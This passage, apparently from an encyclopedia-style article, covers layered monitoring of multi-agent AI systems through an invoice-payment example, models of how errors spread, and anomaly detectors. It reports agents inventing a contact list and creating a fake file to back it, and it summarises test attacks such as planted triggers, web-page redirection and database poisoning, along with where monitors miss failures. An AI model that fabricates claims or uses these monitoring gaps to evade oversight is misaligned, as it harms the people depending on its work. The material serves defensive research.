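# Hierarchical monitoring of multi-agent AI systems

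## What layered monitoring of AI agents is

Hierarchical monitoring of multi-agent AI systems, or layered oversight, means watching groups of AI agents in layers. Some monitors watch a single agent, and others compare the records of several. If one layer cannot resolve an alert, the alert goes to a stronger reviewer and eventually to a person, a process called escalation. Automatic rules can cut off an agent, or a whole part of the system, before anyone reads the alert.

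### Agents and the links between them

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools, with some freedom to choose its next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the steps as a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as opening a file or sending a payment order, and turns the outcomes back into text. A language model that performs one step in a fixed sequence has no such loop, and the report does not count it as an agent.

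A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages or share files while they work on a task, so that what one does can depend on what another did. Shared files are the easiest link to overlook, since an error can spread through a file without any agent sending a message. The agents can all be copies of one design, each working from its own context.

A multi-agent system's topology is the pattern of which agents receive which other agents' output. In a chain, each agent hands its result to the next. In a star, one hub exchanges work with all the others. A mesh connects every agent to every other, and a tree of teams groups agents under supervisors. The topology affects how many links there are to monitor. Twelve agents have 11 links in a chain or a star and 66 in a full mesh. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that dense connections speed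 up both coordination and the spread of errors, while sparse ones slow the spread of an error but also make it harder for the group to correct. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave experiments to later work.

In such a group, a supervisor agent assigns work to other agents and combines their results, so it passes on their errors and adds its own. A monitor raises alerts but does none of the work. It may be a few lines of code that check whether a date field contains a date, a second language model that judges whether an output looks plausible, or a person. A local monitor watches one agent or one link between agents, and a group-level monitor compares or combines records from several.

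Builders often combine the supervisor and monitor roles in one agent. Bisconti and colleagues describe designs in which supervisory agents sit between human operators and worker agents, evaluate the workers' output, flag anomalies and suspend work that crosses a threshold. Such an agent is still a supervisor, because a mistake in its instructions reaches every worker below it. A separate monitor that takes no part in the work must therefore watch it too.

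### One wrong bank detail

Suppose a company uses twelve agents, in three teams of four, to process its supplier invoices. In each team, one agent reads the invoice and copies out the details, another matches them to the order, another maintains the supplier's entry in a file that all three teams share, and the last prepares the payment. Each of these twelve agents has a local monitor. Each team also has a fifth agent, a supervisor, which hands out invoices and releases finished batches. One group-level monitor covers the whole system, and one person is on call. The topology is a tree of teams, except that the shared supplier file links all the agents.

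The example is slightly more advanced than common practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few deliberately connected several agents. The main exception was coding tools that start helper agents to work in parallel. Reid and colleagues also advise against using an agent where a fixed sequence of steps would do, and a cautious firm might well use such a sequence to process its invoices. The agents in this example have more freedom, since they can look for missing details, query a supplier and change the shared file.

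At 9:00 one morning an invoice arrives showing the supplier's account number and, in the footer, the account number of a finance company the supplier no longer works with. The reading agent in the first team copies the finance company's number by mistake. The number is real and correctly formed, and five minutes later it is in the shared supplier file. The money leaves when the bank collects all payments at 16:00.

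| Layer | When it could act | What it has to go on | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local monitor on the reading agent | 9:00 | The invoice and the copied record | Hold the record and raise an alert |
| Local monitors on the other three agents | From 9:01 | A well-formed record going in and another coming out | Little, unless a rule covers changed bank details |
| Group-level monitor, running hourly | 10:00 | Records from all three teams, including past payments to this supplier | Raise an alert and hold payments to the supplier in every team |
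| Supervisor agent | 11:00 | The team's finished batch | Send the invoice back, or release it with the rest |
| Circuit breaker on the payment tool | 16:00 | A count of payments to newly changed accounts, with a limit of five a day | Block all payments once the count passes five |
| Person on call | When an alert arrives | Anything, including a telephone call to the supplier | Cancel the payment and correct the file |

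The monitor nearest the fault has the least information to compare. The copied number appears on the invoice, so checking the record against the invoice finds nothing wrong. The group-level monitor has the supplier's payment history, which shows that the account has changed. This is only an anomaly, a departure from usual behaviour that may or may not be a failure. Suppliers do change banks, so somebody has to ask the supplier. If the alert reaches that person at 15:50, they have ten minutes to do so.

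The circuit breaker, an automatic rule that cuts something off when a measured limit is crossed, does not help in this case because one wrong account is far below a limit of five. A limit of zero would catch it, but would also stop all payments on any day when a supplier really had changed its account.

That trade-off has two standard measures. The catch rate is the share of real failures that a monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Suppose the company handles 10,000 invoices a month and ten of them end up with a wrong bank detail. A monitor with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags nine of the ten, along with about 100 invoices that are in order. The person on call has to open about 109 alerts to find nine errors. Most of the alerts are false even though both rates sound good, because real failures are rare.

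### Noticed, in time, contained

"Catching a failure" can mean three different things, and a system may manage one of them without the others.

The least demanding is that a monitor or a person notices the failure. A catch rate normally measures this and nothing more.

A stricter test is whether the alert comes in time to prevent harm. How much time there is depends on what the agent can do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by authors from companies, universities and civil society, ties the need for live monitoring to three factors: the stakes of an action, whether it can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. It classes financial transactions as irreversible, along with deleting data and sending messages. The deadline for the invoice is therefore 16:00, and a doubtful alert at noon is worth much more than a perfect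 one at 16:05. Real cases fail this test too. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

The last test is containment, which is whether the damage stops. Cancelling the first team's payment still leaves the wrong number in the supplier file. If the second team pays the same supplier the next day, the error has become a cascade, meaning it has spread from one agent to others that build on its work. To contain the failure, someone has to correct the file and find every payment order that used it.

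Reid and colleagues describe a case in which noticing an error was not enough to contain it. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit project AI Digest, agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, a Claude Sonnet model, to look the list up. That agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. People repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the search went on for four days and took more than eight hours of each agent's time until a person stepped in and ended it. Telling the agents about the error did not remove the file or their stored memories, which kept bringing the error back.

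### Where the idea comes from

Layered checking is much older than AI. Firms have long had staff whose work a superior reviews, and they split duties so that the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. Chemical plants place alarms, automatic shutdown and relief valves behind the ordinary controls, each meant to act if the one before it fails. Software has its own version in Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges. An Erlang program can arrange its processes in a tree, where a supervisor process restarts any worker that crashes and, if the crashes continue, gives up and passes the failure to the supervisor above. (An Erlang supervisor does none of the work, so in the vocabulary of AI agents it is closer to a monitor.)

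None of these models fully applies to AI agents. Reid and colleagues accept the comparison with staff for measures such as narrow permissions, separate duties and audit trails. But they note that agents act faster than people can intervene, that one flaw can recur in every copy of a design, and that the threat of dismissal does not deter agents. The software model falls short because an agent can copy the wrong account number and keep running normally, which is harder to notice than a crash.

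In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the fullest proposal for AI agents. They consider a future economy of agents whose combined abilities might amount to general intelligence, although no single agent has it. They propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which the agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring with human overseers, and outside regulation. The scheme is broader than layered monitoring, since the monitoring happens mainly in the third layer. The market rules include circuit breakers, which would range from rate limits on single agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. After every halt, the anomaly would be escalated for analysis. Tomašev and colleagues test none of this, and they say that many of the measures still need developing.

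The term "circuit breaker" has a second, unrelated meaning in AI safety. In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues used it to name a training method that alters a model's internal representations so that the model stops when it starts to produce harmful output. Tomašev and colleagues mention that method in the same paper, as a protection inside a single agent. The breakers in layered monitoring sit outside the model and do not change its internals.

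Other bodies have taken similar positions in less detail. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel from over 30 countries advised on, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the points at which an operator can monitor a system: the hardware, the users' requests, the inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. The possible responses range from keeping a log to shutting the system down. They expect that monitoring how agents interact with tools and with one another will improve oversight, and they describe automatically collecting records of these interactions as an active area of research. They are doubtful about relying on a person alone, because decisions often come too fast and people tend to trust automated systems too much. As of February 2026, before the July incident at OpenAI,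 they had found little evidence of failures spreading between agents in deployed systems. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, whose ten principles include multi-agent stability, assurance while the system runs, interruptibility and human oversight.

There is agreement on the principle, but Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is not yet mature enough for the number and complexity of agents that companies are deploying. Their article is an opinion piece, and Srikumar also co-wrote the Partnership on AI report, so the two publications should not count as independent sources.

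The main argument for layers is that a monitor close to an agent can act within seconds and locate the fault, while light checks on everything reserve thorough review for the few cases that need it. There is some evidence that light checks save computation. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the extra computation required by one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavy one only on what the light check flagged. However, that filter screens for policy violations, which is simpler than following a group of agents.

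The main doubt is that the layers may fail together. Tomašev and colleagues claim that their layers are robust only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated, and Bisconti and colleagues point out that supervisory models can inherit the biases of the agents they watch, because they are the same kind of model. A correlated miss is a failure that several monitors overlook for the same reason. If the reading agent, its local monitor and the group-level monitor all run on one model, and that model tends to mistake the account in the footer for the right one, the three checks may be no more effective than one.

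## How one agent's error spreads through a group

### Why agents adopt each other's mistakes

Agents that run on the same model tend to share its blind spots, but a group of entirely different models would also accept many of each other's errors. A language model generates text from everything in its context, where instructions, tool results and other agents' guesses all appear as text. In the invoice example, the matching agent receives a record with a supplier's name, an amount and an account number, and its task is to find the order. Orders contain no bank details, so the agent cannot check the account number against the order and passes it on. The record does not show that the number came from the footer, and once the number is in the supplier file, it looks more official than it did on the invoice.

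In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim, or if its conclusion or action depends on it. A mention that rejects the claim does not count. By this definition, the payment agent adopts the claim that the account belongs to the supplier when it prepares a payment to that account, even though it never writes the claim.

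Their definition of an error includes claims that contradict the facts, such as the finance company's number, and claims that the agent's own evidence does not support. If the matching agent reported that the order confirmed the account, that claim would be unsupported, because the order lists no account. A local monitor that can read the agent's input could detect that false report, but not the wrong number itself.

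Agreement within a group can make an error harder to correct. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "conformity bias" for agents reinforcing each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. For example, if three agents report the same wrong account number, they seem to confirm it independently, even when all three read it in the same supplier file.

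*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases from tests in which agents estimated probabilities. In one, the agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, agents worked in sequence and ended with a confident estimate, although no later agent had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are single cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

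### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie and colleagues treat a false claim like an infection. They follow one claim through a group of agents in rounds and calculate, from only a few quantities, how likely each agent is to have adopted it.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| s_i(t) | Probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t | 1 for the reading agent at 9:00, 0 for the others |
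| S(t) | Average of s_i(t) over all agents, or the expected share of the group that has adopted the claim | One twelfth at 9:00 |
| a_ij | 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, otherwise 0 | 1 for the matching agent, which reads the reading agent's record |
| A | The grid of all the a_ij, which describes the topology | 12 rows and 12 columns |
| β | Transmission: the probability that an agent adopts the claim in one round from one other agent that has it | How readily the matching agent passes on the number |
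| δ | Recovery: the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check | How often an agent goes back and corrects the number |

An agent can have the claim in the next round for one of two reasons. It may have had it already and not dropped it, which has probability (1 − δ) · s_i(t). Or it did not have it, and at least one of the agents it reads passed it on. To calculate the chance of that, Xie and colleagues first take the chance that a given agent j does not pass the claim on, which is 1 − β · s_j(t). They multiply these chances for all the agents that agent i reads, which gives the probability that none of them succeeds, and subtract the result from 1. The full update rule is:

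s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t))]

∏ⱼ means multiplication over all agents j. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads the output of one agent that is wrong has a 37% chance of adopting the error in that round. If it reads the output of three such agents, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. This calculation treats the three exposures as independent, but copies of one model probably accept or reject a claim together, so 75% is a rough estimate.

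While very few agents have the claim, the rule simplifies to multiplying the total error by about (1 − δ) + β · ρ(A) each round, so the error grows if β · ρ(A) is greater than δ. Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the grid A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It is roughly the factor by which the number of routes through the group grows with each further step. In a mesh of twelve agents, each agent can send messages to the other eleven, and ρ(A) is 11. In a star of twelve, the hub can send messages to the other eleven, but they can send messages only to the hub, and ρ(A) is the square root of 11, about 3.3. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis and do not claim that it predicts risk accurately.

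Monitoring can act on either side of the criterion. Blocking a false message before anyone reads it lowers β, which is how the message-screening defence of Xie and colleagues works in their fits. Correcting agents that already have the error raises δ. In a dense group, correction alone may not be enough. With β at 0.37 in a twelve-agent mesh, β · ρ(A) is about 4.1, while δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The error would grow at first even if every agent dropped it after one round, because each would already have passed it to several others.

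### The invoice agents as a mesh

To find realistic values for β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they gave one of five agents a random codeword. They counted how many agents had the codeword in their output over five rounds and 20 trials for each topology, then fitted β and δ to the observed curve. In the table below, ρ(A) and the product are calculated from the links in each topology.

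| Five agents | β | δ | ρ(A) | β · ρ(A) | Share reached at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, links in both directions | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

Suppose that all twelve invoice agents read each other's output, that the values for the mesh apply to them, and that only the reading agent is wrong at the start. After one round, the reading agent still has the wrong number with probability 0.975, and each of the other eleven has it with probability 0.37, so about 5.0 agents have it on average. In the second round, every agent reads several others that may be wrong, so the probability for each of the eleven rises to about 0.90 and the average reaches 10.9 agents.

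If the first team is closed off, so that its four agents read only each other, the average number of wrong agents is 2.1 after one round and 3.0 after two. The error still spreads quickly inside the team, but it never reaches the other eight agents. In this illustration, the growth criterion is accurate only for the first round. It predicts a fivefold increase per round, which would give 25 wrong agents after the second round in a group of only twelve.

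These numbers are not a reliable forecast. The codeword had no meaning, so β measures how often agents repeated a string of characters, which may differ from how often they accept a plausible falsehood. Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to runs in which the planted text had a meaning. For two mesh frameworks, β was 0.27 and 0.36, close to the codeword value, but the curves matched the data less well.

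Another problem is that the fitted β is 0.92 in a chain but 0.37 in a mesh. If it depended only on the agents, it should be about the same in both. Perhaps an agent with one message to read repeats more of it than an agent with four. If so, β would be even lower in a mesh of twelve, and the illustration overstates how fast the error spreads.

### Why the criterion fails for a chain

In the table, the error reached 92% of the chain, even though the chain's β · ρ(A) is zero and the criterion therefore predicts that an error should never grow. This is possible because ρ(A) describes growth that could go on indefinitely. In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so ρ(A) is zero, and β · ρ(A) is zero however high β is. In a company that pays invoices, an error can still reach the payment before it stops spreading.

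Suppose an invoice team of four agents works as a strict chain with the fitted values. The wrong number has a 0.92³, or 78%, chance of getting through all three handovers without delay. After three rounds, an average of 3.7 of the four agents have it.

Xie and colleagues define their chain as one-way in the appendix but do not discuss how this affects the criterion. They report threshold results only for a star and a mesh. If a single link is added so that the matching agent can return a record to the reading agent, ρ(A) rises from 0 to 1 and the criterion predicts growth, although the risk to the payment has hardly changed. Because ρ(A) is 0 for a one-way chain, anyone who used the criterion to choose a topology would rate the chain as safe when it is not. A more useful measure for a chain is the product of the chances that the error is passed on at each handover.

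### What happened in six frameworks

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues used an error with meaningful content. They tested six frameworks (software packages for connecting agents), with three or four agents in each. They gave the entry-point agent an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved, then counted the agents that used the notice.

In five of the six frameworks, the notice reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, it reached 89.2% of agents on average. Several of the groups included a reviewer or quality tester, so assigning an agent that role does not reliably stop an error. In one of the stars, most agents had the error by the second step, and in the meshes, most had it by the third. In the chains, it spread one agent at a time.

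The 100% figures are probably close to a worst case. Xie and colleagues put the notice in the agent's system-level instructions, which models learn to follow, so the agent had little basis for rejecting it. When they placed a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result in most settings. The experiment is therefore better evidence about errors with official standing than about stray mistakes. The wrong account number gains that standing when it enters the supplier file.

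How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. Xie and colleagues planted errors in two star frameworks, either in the supervisor at the hub or in a worker. The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks when the error started in the supervisor, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started in a worker. A worker's error can reach the other workers only if the supervisor adopts it first.

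This result counts both for and against supervisor agents, because adding one to a group reduces the danger from many agents but concentrates it in the supervisor. The supervisor also protects the group only if errors can't bypass it. In the invoice example they can, because all three teams read the supplier file without asking any supervisor.

Xie and colleagues also varied the time of the correction. Before an intervention at step 2, there had been an average of 1.0 polluted rounds, in which the error had added to the agents' shared material. The average was 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They call this "consensus inertia" and argue that a late correction has to overcome more accumulated work. The argument is plausible, but these averages are not a test of it, because they measure the error that built up before the intervention and would rise with time even if every correction worked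 perfectly. Better evidence comes from the AI Village, where repeated corrections failed to end the search for the invented contact list.

### When later agents remove errors

Errors do not always spread. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on topics such as photosynthesis, DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model received the question with all the earlier answers and wrote a new version. The researchers split each answer into single claims and scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more unsupported content. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last.

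They also followed individual unsupported claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. Most of the remaining claims disappeared from the text. Some of the improvement also removed correct content, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the chain. A single model that could look up documents was more accurate, at 0.815.

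The size of the improvement is doubtful, because the published averages imply that the three models always worked in the same order in the main experiment. GPT-5.3 came first and had the highest score for unsupported content, while LLaMA-3-70B came last and had the lowest, so part of the fall may reflect a difference between the models. Jamshidi and colleagues also tested all six possible orders. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last. Working from earlier answers therefore did help, but it probably explains only a little over half of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272.

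The errors here were of a different kind from those Xie and colleagues studied, which may be why the results seem to contradict each other. A model can recognise a false statement about photosynthesis because its training text covers the subject at length, but that text doesn't include where a company keeps its data or a supplier's account number. Later agents can correct an error only if they have independent evidence about it, and in office work they often have none.

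Another study supports this explanation. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested six arrangements of agents, including chains, meshes and debates, on questions that came with source documents. When they planted a factual error in the agents' shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when they planted the error in only one agent's input. The other agents still had the correct documents, which was usually enough for the group to avoid being misled.

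In the invoice example, only the reading agent has the wrong number at 9:00, and any agent that looked up the existing entry in the supplier file would find a different one. At 9:05 the wrong number replaces that entry, so an agent that later checks a payment against the file finds no discrepancy. The check is therefore much more useful before the file changes than afterwards.

### Predicting the spread from single agents

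Yu and colleagues also developed REPA, a method that uses measurements of individual agents to predict how an error will affect the whole system. They run the system twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model compares each agent's input and output in the two runs and scores the differences on four scales, which cover factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the sources and relevance to the task.

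They estimate two grids of numbers for each agent v from many such pairs. The first, A_v, describes how changes in the planted error and in other agents' outputs alter what agent v receives. (It is unrelated to the grid A in the epidemic model.) The second, M_v, describes how a change in what the agent receives alters what it produces. The predicted change in the agent's output is M_v · A_v multiplied by the changes that reach it.

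Yu and colleagues predict the final result by applying these grids to the planted error in the order in which the agents work, using each predicted output as part of the next agent's input. If an error can take several routes, they add up the contributions from each route. If agents work in repeated rounds, each further round counts as a new set of agents, so every route has an end. The method therefore works for a one-way chain, where the growth criterion fails.

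A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this is useful. Suppose the matching agent passes on 90% of an error, the agent that maintains the supplier file passes on 20% because it compares new entries with old ones, and the payment agent passes on 90%. Then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 16%, of the error reaches the payment. Without that comparison, the file agent might also pass on 90%, and about 73% would reach the payment. A designer who measured each agent separately could see which one protects the system.

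Yu and colleagues tested whether REPA ranked conditions correctly by vulnerability. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement averaged 0.84 across three Qwen models (1 is a perfect match). A direct regression from the planted error to the final output, with no information about the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. It is therefore more useful for deciding which design needs attention than for estimating the damage.

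The same measurements can help locate a fault, but the agent whose output changes most may only be passing on an error from an earlier agent. Yu and colleagues disabled the first agent in a workflow and tried to identify it from the records. Picking the agent with the largest change identified it in 43% of cases. When they first subtracted the part of each agent's change that came from the agents before it, they identified it in 77%, and the false positive rate fell from 23% to 5%. They call this test exploratory, and it covered a single type of fault.

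REPA needs a clean run to compare with the faulty one, and a live system does not provide a clean run. A company could run such pairs before deploying its agents, but it could not use them to check the invoice that arrived at 9:00.

### Failures without a false claim

The epidemic model follows a single false claim, but agents can also fail as a group when every message is true. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,600 traces, or complete records of runs, from seven frameworks. The researchers studied 150 traces closely to derive a list of 14 types of failure, known as MAST, then used a language model to apply it to the whole collection. The types fall into three groups: faults in the design of the system, poor coordination between agents, and missing or incorrect verification. The study used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which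 are now several generations old, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to how often each failure occurs today.

A loop is the simplest example. The matching agent returns an invoice to the reading agent because the order number is missing. The reading agent rereads the invoice, finds no order number and sends back the same record. This can continue past the payment deadline, and a monitor that checks each message for errors will find none.

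Lost context can do more damage. Suppose the person on call tells the first team at noon to hold all payments to one supplier. By 15:00 the conversation has become too long for the payment agent's context, the software drops the oldest part, including the instruction, and the agent pays the supplier. In other cases the information exists but does not reach the agent that needs it. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system based partly on MAST, lists failing to share critical data and disregarding another agent's contribution as separate failures. An agent in the second team might know that the finance company no longer works with the supplier but have no instruction to pass this on.

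MAST's list does not fit every group of agents, because it comes from systems that share a workspace and central coordination. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. That seems too strong for repeated steps, since two agents with separate memories could still keep returning the same invoice to each other. But a company whose agents deal directly with a supplier's agents can expect failures that are not on the list.

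These failures can let false claims spread when verification is skipped or faulty. If the supervisor agent approves a batch after counting the invoices but not comparing any account numbers, it cannot find the error, and the batch reaches the payment tool marked as approved. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests checking a different place for each group of failures in MAST: the instructions each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for calling the work finished.

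Some evidence suggests that faulty verification is a useful warning sign. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification separated the two better than any other type of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so a monitor that raised an alert at every incorrect verification would have caught nearly all the failures but also flagged half of the successful runs.

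## Local monitors: detecting anomalies in a single agent

Local monitors, which see only one agent or one link between agents, come in four main kinds. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive to run and gives a failure in the invoice example that each would miss.

| Kind | Input | Computation | Output | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and format checks | One message or tool call | Compare it with conditions that somebody wrote in advance | Pass or fail | A valid account number that belongs to the wrong company |
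| Statistical baseline | A measured quantity, such as seconds per invoice | Calculate its distance from the agent's past average | A score, with an alert above a threshold | A wrong number copied in the usual time |
| Learned model of normal behaviour | A sequence of steps, as measurements or text | Reconstruct or predict the sequence and measure the error | A score, with an alert above a threshold | A mistake that the agent also made in the training runs |
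| Language-model judge | The agent's instructions, steps and output | Generate a verdict from the text | A label, often with a reason | A wrong number that nothing in the text contradicts |

### Rules and format checks

A rule works if somebody can state in advance what a correct record looks like. In the invoice system, a rule could require an order number, an amount above zero and an account number with valid check digits, which expose most typing errors. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault such checks find, set in an invented refund system. One agent writes a field called "amount" where the refund tool expects "refund_amount", and a format check flags the mismatch a third of a second before the tool rejects the request.

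Rules take almost no compute to run and always give the same result for the same input, so they are easy to test. They fail when every step is valid but the overall result is wrong. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a patient asks a scheduling agent to keep an appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the appointment first and then finds no free slot, although every tool call returns success. A rule about the order of the two calls would catch this, but someone would have to think of it in advance. It is harder to imagine a rule that would catch the mistake of their expense agent, which classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it.

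### Statistical baselines

A statistical baseline describes what is usual for an agent, without any statement of what is correct. The monitor keeps the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of some quantity from past runs, and converts each new value x into a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose the reading agent takes 40 seconds per invoice on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. An invoice that takes 52 seconds has a z-score of 2.4, so a monitor with a threshold of 2 raises an alert.

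If the values follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them exceed a threshold of 2 by chance when nothing has changed. Twelve local monitors that each run 50 checks an hour, or about two per invoice, together run 600 checks an hour. They would raise about 14 false alarms an hour, or nearly 100 between 9:00 and 16:00. A threshold of 3 would reduce false alarms to less than one an hour, but the monitors would miss more of the smaller changes.

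Some faults produce exactly such small changes. Suppose a fault makes the agent reread part of every invoice, so that its average time rises from 40 to 46.5 seconds. That is a steady drift of 1.3 standard deviations, which stays below the threshold of 2 on average. A cumulative-sum detector, a method that statisticians developed in the 1950s for factory quality control, adds up these small excesses:

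S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

S_t is the running total after step t, starting from zero. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not offset a later fault. With k = 0.5, the drift adds an average of 0.8 per invoice. The total reaches about 4.8 after six invoices and 5.6 after seven, so a detector with a limit of 5 triggers at about the seventh invoice.

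The simple threshold would still raise alerts during this time, because individual values vary around the new average and about a quarter of them would exceed 2. But those alerts would look the same as the 14 false ones it already produces every hour. With k = 0.5 and a limit of 5, the cumulative-sum detector gives a false alarm only about once in 930 checks, or roughly two every three hours at 600 checks an hour. A simple threshold with equally few false alarms would need about 26 invoices on average to detect the same drift. These figures assume independent, normally distributed values. Real processing times include more extreme values, so a company should expect more false alarms.

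### Learning what normal runs look like

A learned model can use many quantities at once, as well as the order of the agent's steps. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list. If it is trained only on normal runs, it rebuilds unfamiliar runs less accurately than normal ones, so the error can serve as an anomaly score.

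*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) applies this design to the plans of single agents. The detector checks whether a plan fits its task and whether the steps form a plausible sequence. Advani trained it on 5,752 normal plans. For the main test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three steps that did not belong, such as closing a music app partway through a search for new songs. The detector caught 91% of the altered plans, and 94% of its flags were correct, which implies a false alarm rate of about 5%. The best standard outlier detector caught only 57%, because the standard detectors averaged all the steps of a plan together, so one faulty step had little effect on the result.

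The detector took 32 milliseconds per decision, while three language-model judges that Advani called over the internet took 557 to 735. But the best of those judges was slightly more accurate, and the detector became less accurate on plans of more than ten steps. It flagged 92% of 184 logs of real failures in multi-agent systems. That figure is hard to interpret because the set contained no normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

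### LumiMAS

*LumiMAS* logs the start and end of a system's run and of each agent's work, along with every language model call, tool use and error. From these events it calculates 35 measurements for each agent's turn, including the duration, the amount of text read and written, tool failures and repeated actions. It also converts each model output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. One autoencoder learns from the measurements, another from the text vectors, and a third from the compressed versions of both.

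The developers trained the autoencoders on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. Training required no examples of failures, but the developers set the alarm threshold using 200 labelled runs, half of which contained failures. A company would therefore need some known failures to set the threshold the same way.

The main tests covered seven kinds of failure. Three were attacks through the user's prompt: one forced the agent to write output that the software could not read, one supplied false information, and one planted an instruction that took effect only for an agent with a certain name. A fourth attack used a web page to send an agent from link to link, and a fifth put false entries into a database that the agents consulted. The last two failures were hallucination (invented content) and bias, for which the developers built two question-answering applications where these failures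 are easy to recognise.

The table compares the combined detector with a judge running on GPT-4o, which read each agent's input and output.

| Failure | *LumiMAS*: catch rate | *LumiMAS*: false alarm rate | Judge: catch rate | Judge: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Attacks through the prompt (average of three) | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
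| Attack through a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False entries in a database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

Across the seven tests, the combined detector on average caught 77% of the failures and flagged 27% of the harmless runs. At those rates, the invoice company would catch about eight of its ten wrong bank details a month, but it would also flag about 2,700 correct invoices, more than one person could check by telephone.

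The database attack most resembles the error in the supplier file, and on this attack the detector flagged harmless runs slightly more often than poisoned ones. A false entry changes what the agents write but may hardly affect how long they work or which tools they use. The autoencoder that used only text did better, with a catch rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 28%, so the extra measurements made detection worse in this case.

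The detector took 0.057 seconds on average to make a decision, without calling a language model, while the fastest method that used one took about 8.4 seconds. Training the combined detector took less than five minutes on one graphics card, or a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. In the developers' tests, having a language model review each flagged run lowered the average false alarm rate from 28% to 10%, but also lowered the catch rate from 76% to 68%.

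Only part of *LumiMAS* is a local monitor. Its 35 measurements describe one agent at a time, but its autoencoders process them in sequence across all the agents to learn how the whole system normally runs. The detection figures therefore depend on combining signals from multiple agents, and a monitor with access to only one agent might do worse.

### Predicting the next step

MASC, which Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction*, scores each step as soon as an agent has produced it. It uses the task and all the earlier steps to predict a vector for the next step, then compares the prediction with what the agent actually did:

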